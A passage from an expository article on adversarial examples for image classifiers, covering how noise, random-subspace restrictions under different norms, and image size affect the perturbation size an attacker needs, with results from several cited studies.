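They also used the formula to predict how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values. Rounding to steps of size Δ acts much like per-pixel noise of up to Δ/2, so for a 224 by 224 colour image the tolerable step is about 315 times the worst-case ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker could change the label by moving every value by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network should tolerate steps of about 32, which leaves eight levels per colour channel. The prediction was a good approximation for 8,000 photographs, and VGG-19 gave most of them the same label with as few as three bits per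 value.

A harder test used noise that affects only nearly white pixels. For 30,000 photographs, the theory predicted a noise length between 0.5√d and 2√d times r\* at a share of 15%. The measured length was roughly in that range for most images, but often exceeded it for those with many white pixels. White pixels tend to lie in the background, so they probably affect the network's output less than randomly chosen pixels would.

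Evidence from a different group supports the size of the gap. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports results for 2,000 random perturbations of each ImageNet photograph, drawn from a ball with ten times the radius of a successful adversarial perturbation. For both ResNet-50 and VGG-19, at most 2.5% of the images changed label under even one of these perturbations. If the boundary were flat and the adversarial perturbation were the shortest possible, even one change would be extremely unlikely, because the noise's component towards the boundary would have to be 39 standard deviations above its mean. For the images that did change label, either the boundary must curve towards the image or the attack must have found a perturbation much longer than r\*.

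### The price of a subspace depends on the norm

These results all concern noise, which involves no search. Godfrey and six colleagues studied an attacker who searches inside a random subspace under different norms, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step gradient attack.

They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Each image had its own random subspace, usually the span of m randomly chosen pixel values, so the attacker could change only those values. For MNIST with the Euclidean norm, they also tried uniformly random subspaces and got similar results. They tested 32 values each of the budget ε and of m on the two smaller datasets, and 8 of each on ImageNet.

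PGD with a common choice of step size often failed to use its whole perturbation budget, which would have made the attack look weaker than it was. The step size was therefore chosen from a random-walk estimate of how far 16 steps would carry the perturbation, then doubled to be safe.

For each m, they plotted the share of misclassified images against ε. The curves for different m had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a horizontal stretch. They almost coincided when plotted against

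ε × (m/d)^(1/q).

For the Euclidean norm this is ε√(m/d), the same quantity that determines the fooling rate for flat boundaries. For ℓ∞ it is ε × m/d, so a small subspace reduces it much more.

The formula follows from the linear classifier. Suppose the attacker may change only m chosen input numbers. The worst-case formula still applies, but only the weights on those numbers count, so the smallest perturbation has ℓp norm

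|w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖_q,

where w_S is the list of the m chosen weights. If the choice is random, the sum of |wᵢ|^q over the chosen weights is on average a share m/d of the sum over all d. Taking the q-th root shows that ‖w_S‖_q is about (m/d)^(1/q) times ‖w‖_q, so the perturbation must be (d/m)^(1/q) times as large as in the full space.

| Share of input numbers the attacker may change | ℓ∞ budget must grow by | Euclidean budget must grow by |
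|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |

An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so an attacker who loses 90% of the pixels also loses 90% of the effect. A Euclidean budget is shared across pixels, so the attacker can change the remaining ones more.

This gives a simple way to estimate the risk when an attacker controls only part of a system's input. If the attacker can reach 50 of 500 sensor readings, for example, an engineer can attack all 500 with a tenth of the per-reading limit and expect about the same success rate.

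Godfrey and colleagues also report that the success rate falls markedly only once m is below about 10% of d. This can be consistent with a tenfold increase in the required budget at 10%, because ordinary networks often fail at tiny budgets and an attacker may start with far more than necessary. The 10% figure therefore depends on the budgets they tested. The formula has no threshold, and losing even a few pixels would make an attacker less successful if their budget were only just sufficient in the full space.

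Images that the network misclassified before any perturbation count as successes in these experiments. The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of about 73%, so its curves all start near 27% at a budget of zero and must agree there. Agreement is more informative in the middle of the range, where the success rate changes quickly.

Godfrey and colleagues take the result as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear around each input. They also compare it with a formula from a theory based on the geometry of high-dimensional cubes. Under that formula, attack success at a fixed budget would not depend on m for the Euclidean or ℓ∞ norm. They stop short of calling the data inconsistent with the theory, because the formula comes from a chain of inequalities not meant to give exact values.

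### Random directions under a per-pixel limit

The derivation needs m coordinates for the subspace that preserve the ℓp norm. When the subspace is a set of pixels, the changes to those pixels work for every p, because unchanged pixels do not affect the norm. A uniformly random subspace has such coordinates only for the Euclidean norm. Its directions mix all the pixels, so the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is not the ℓ∞ norm of its m coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues did not test random subspaces under an ℓ∞ (per-pixel) limit, although black-box attackers often use random directions under that limit.

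If a linear classifier's weights are as evenly spread as those of a random direction, the ℓ∞ norm needed to change the label within the subspace can still be bounded. The shortest Euclidean perturbation in the subspace that changes the label has length √(d/m) r\*. Any perturbation at least that long must change some pixel by at least its length divided by √d, so the ℓ∞ norm must be at least 0.8√(d/m) times the worst case. The shortest Euclidean perturbation has roughly Gaussian entries, and the largest of 150,528 such entries is about 4.6 times the typical one, so an ℓ∞ norm of about 3.7√(d/m) times the worst case is enough to change the label.

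The smallest adversarial perturbation within a random subspace of 1% of the dimensions is thus between 8 and 37 times as large in ℓ∞ norm as the smallest unrestricted one, compared with 100 times for a random 1% of the pixels. For random subspaces, this factor again grows as the square root of the ratio of the total dimension to the subspace dimension, but with a larger constant.

An attacker who does not need to stay in the subspace does better still. They can estimate the gradient from m random directions, then change every pixel by the full limit, using the sign of its estimated slope. With Gaussian weights, this step makes ρ times as much progress as one with the true signs, where ρ ≈ √(m/d) is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients. The perturbation must therefore be about √(d/m) times larger than with the true signs, the same factor as in the Euclidean case.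 The formula for the number of directions needed, m = d(r\*/ε)², then also holds under a per-pixel limit, provided that both r\* and ε are ℓ∞ norms.

### The exception at p = 1

For an ℓ1 budget the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula implies that restricting the attack to fewer pixels does not weaken it. On MNIST this was roughly true when m was a large fraction of d, but attack success fell in the smallest subspaces.

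The linear case explains the fall. The ℓ1 attacker changes only the pixel with the largest weight, and the largest of m weights is smaller than the largest of d. If the weights are Gaussian and d = 150,528, an attacker limited to 10% of the pixels needs about 1.13 times the budget of an unrestricted attacker, and one limited to 1% needs about 1.32 times that budget. Godfrey and colleagues rescaled their MNIST curves with a similar correction, which helped in the smallest subspaces but shifted the curves too far in somewhat larger ones.

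Part of the trouble was the attack, whose success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sometimes fell as the ℓ1 budget rose, which cannot happen with a perfect search. Godfrey and colleagues also tried changing only the most important pixel at each step, as the linear theory recommends. This version did poorly with large budgets and failed on ImageNet, perhaps because 16 steps can change at most 16 pixel values.

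Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, showed that strong ℓ1 attacks do not need to concentrate their changes in a few pixels. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success. For one attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%. With that cap, an attacker must change at least 1,275 pixel values to use the full budget of 20.

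Many pixels must therefore be almost as useful as the best one, which is consistent with the small effect of losing most of them. The same experiments confirm that ℓ1 searches are unreliable. On a vision transformer, the cap of 4/255 raised one attack's success from 63.5% to 67.3%, although a stricter limit cannot help an attacker who searches perfectly.

### How larger images change r\*

Confining a perturbation to a random m-dimensional subspace increases the size it needs to change the classifier's output by a factor that depends on m/d. The number of random directions, m, that an attacker needs for a larger image therefore also depends on how r\* changes with image size.

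Let b be the average change allowed per input number, in the sense of a root mean square. The Euclidean budget is then ε = b√d, and the count m = d(r\*/ε)² becomes

m = (r\*/b)².

The input dimension cancels out, so at a fixed per-pixel budget a larger image needs more random directions only if its r\* is larger.

Two simple cases help interpret the measurements. If a network began by averaging blocks of pixels down to a small image, the attacker would have to repeat the same change across each block to alter that image, so r\* would grow like √d and the number of directions like d. Alternatively, r\* could stay constant as the image grows, in which case the number of directions would also stay constant.

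Theory suggests that r\* stays constant as the input dimension d grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d. By the dual-norm formula, the worst-case per-pixel change needed to alter the prediction then shrinks like 1/√d if the score stays the same size. If the gradient is also evenly spread across pixels, its Euclidean norm stays constant, and so does r\*.

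*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on clustered data. Training leaves the network's output sensitive to changes in directions along which the data do not vary, and an attacker can exploit this. As d grows and the data stay equally complex, the paper's upper bound on the Euclidean length of a perturbation in these directions levels off, while its bound on the ℓ∞ norm falls to zero.

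They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy. One method of estimating the number of independent ways the images vary gave between 21 and 23 at every size, while d, the number of input values, rose from 12,288 to 307,200. When the perturbation could change each pixel by the same maximum amount at every size, the networks for larger images were more vulnerable.

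Larger inputs do not always make a network less robust. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that adversarially trained networks became more accurate under ℓ∞ attack as test images were enlarged, up to 256 by 256 pixels. The networks were not retrained on the larger images, so enlarging them also changed the apparent size of objects.

### An estimate from the same images at four sizes

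In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) kept the image content fixed and trained a separate network for each image size. They used three collections of large images, which they shrank to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Two collections were photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and the third was AI-generated pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten generators. They combined the four sizes with four architectures and four training methods or defences, which gave 64 networks per collection.

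For each network they searched for the smallest Euclidean perturbation of every correctly labelled test image. They report the mean squared error, averaged over all d input numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images. The square root of d times this error is the 90th percentile of r\*.

For the most robust network on the seed photographs, the error fell about 15-fold, from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, while d grew 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000. The estimated r\* therefore rose from 2.9 to 4.6, and the number of random directions needed at a fixed per-pixel budget rose about 2.5-fold. Both increases are inferred from the reported distortions and the square-root law, since the study did not include an attack in random subspaces.

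The most robust architecture was not the same at both sizes, so the table also compares individual architectures with themselves.

| Images | Network | r\* at 64 pixels | r\* at 400 pixels | Change in directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | most robust at each size | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 times |
| Seeds | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7 | 4.6 | 7 times |
| Food | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7 times |
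| Food | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.41 | 0.91 | 5 times |
| AI-generated | most robust at each size | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.8 times |
| AI-generated | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.17 times |

In every row, r\* grew far less than 39-fold. It still grew noticeably on the seed and food photographs, so these networks fall between the two simple cases. On the AI-generated pictures, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 became so fragile at 400 pixels that fooling it would take fewer directions than at 64. The differences between image generators may lie in fine detail, which shrinking the images removes.

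At a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the most robust seed networks would require about 8,300 random directions for images 64 pixels wide (two-thirds of all dimensions) and about 21,000 for images 400 pixels wide (4%). The ordinary ResNet-50 on food photographs would require about 170 and 840 at the same two sizes. Training therefore matters far more than image size to an attacker who pays per query.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked a common explanation for the vulnerability of large images. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class's images are spread widely enough over the space of possible images. The researchers estimated the volume that each class occupies, at sizes up to 96 pixels, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with d. The theorems therefore give no useful bound, and the trend could come from the data,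 the networks or both.

Finally, they measured how much the mean squared error rises when the network must be made to predict one chosen wrong class. Averaged over the possible target classes, it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9, depending on the images and their size. When d and the budget are fixed, the number of random directions needed is proportional to that error, so a targeted attacker would need 2.2 to 3.9 times as many.
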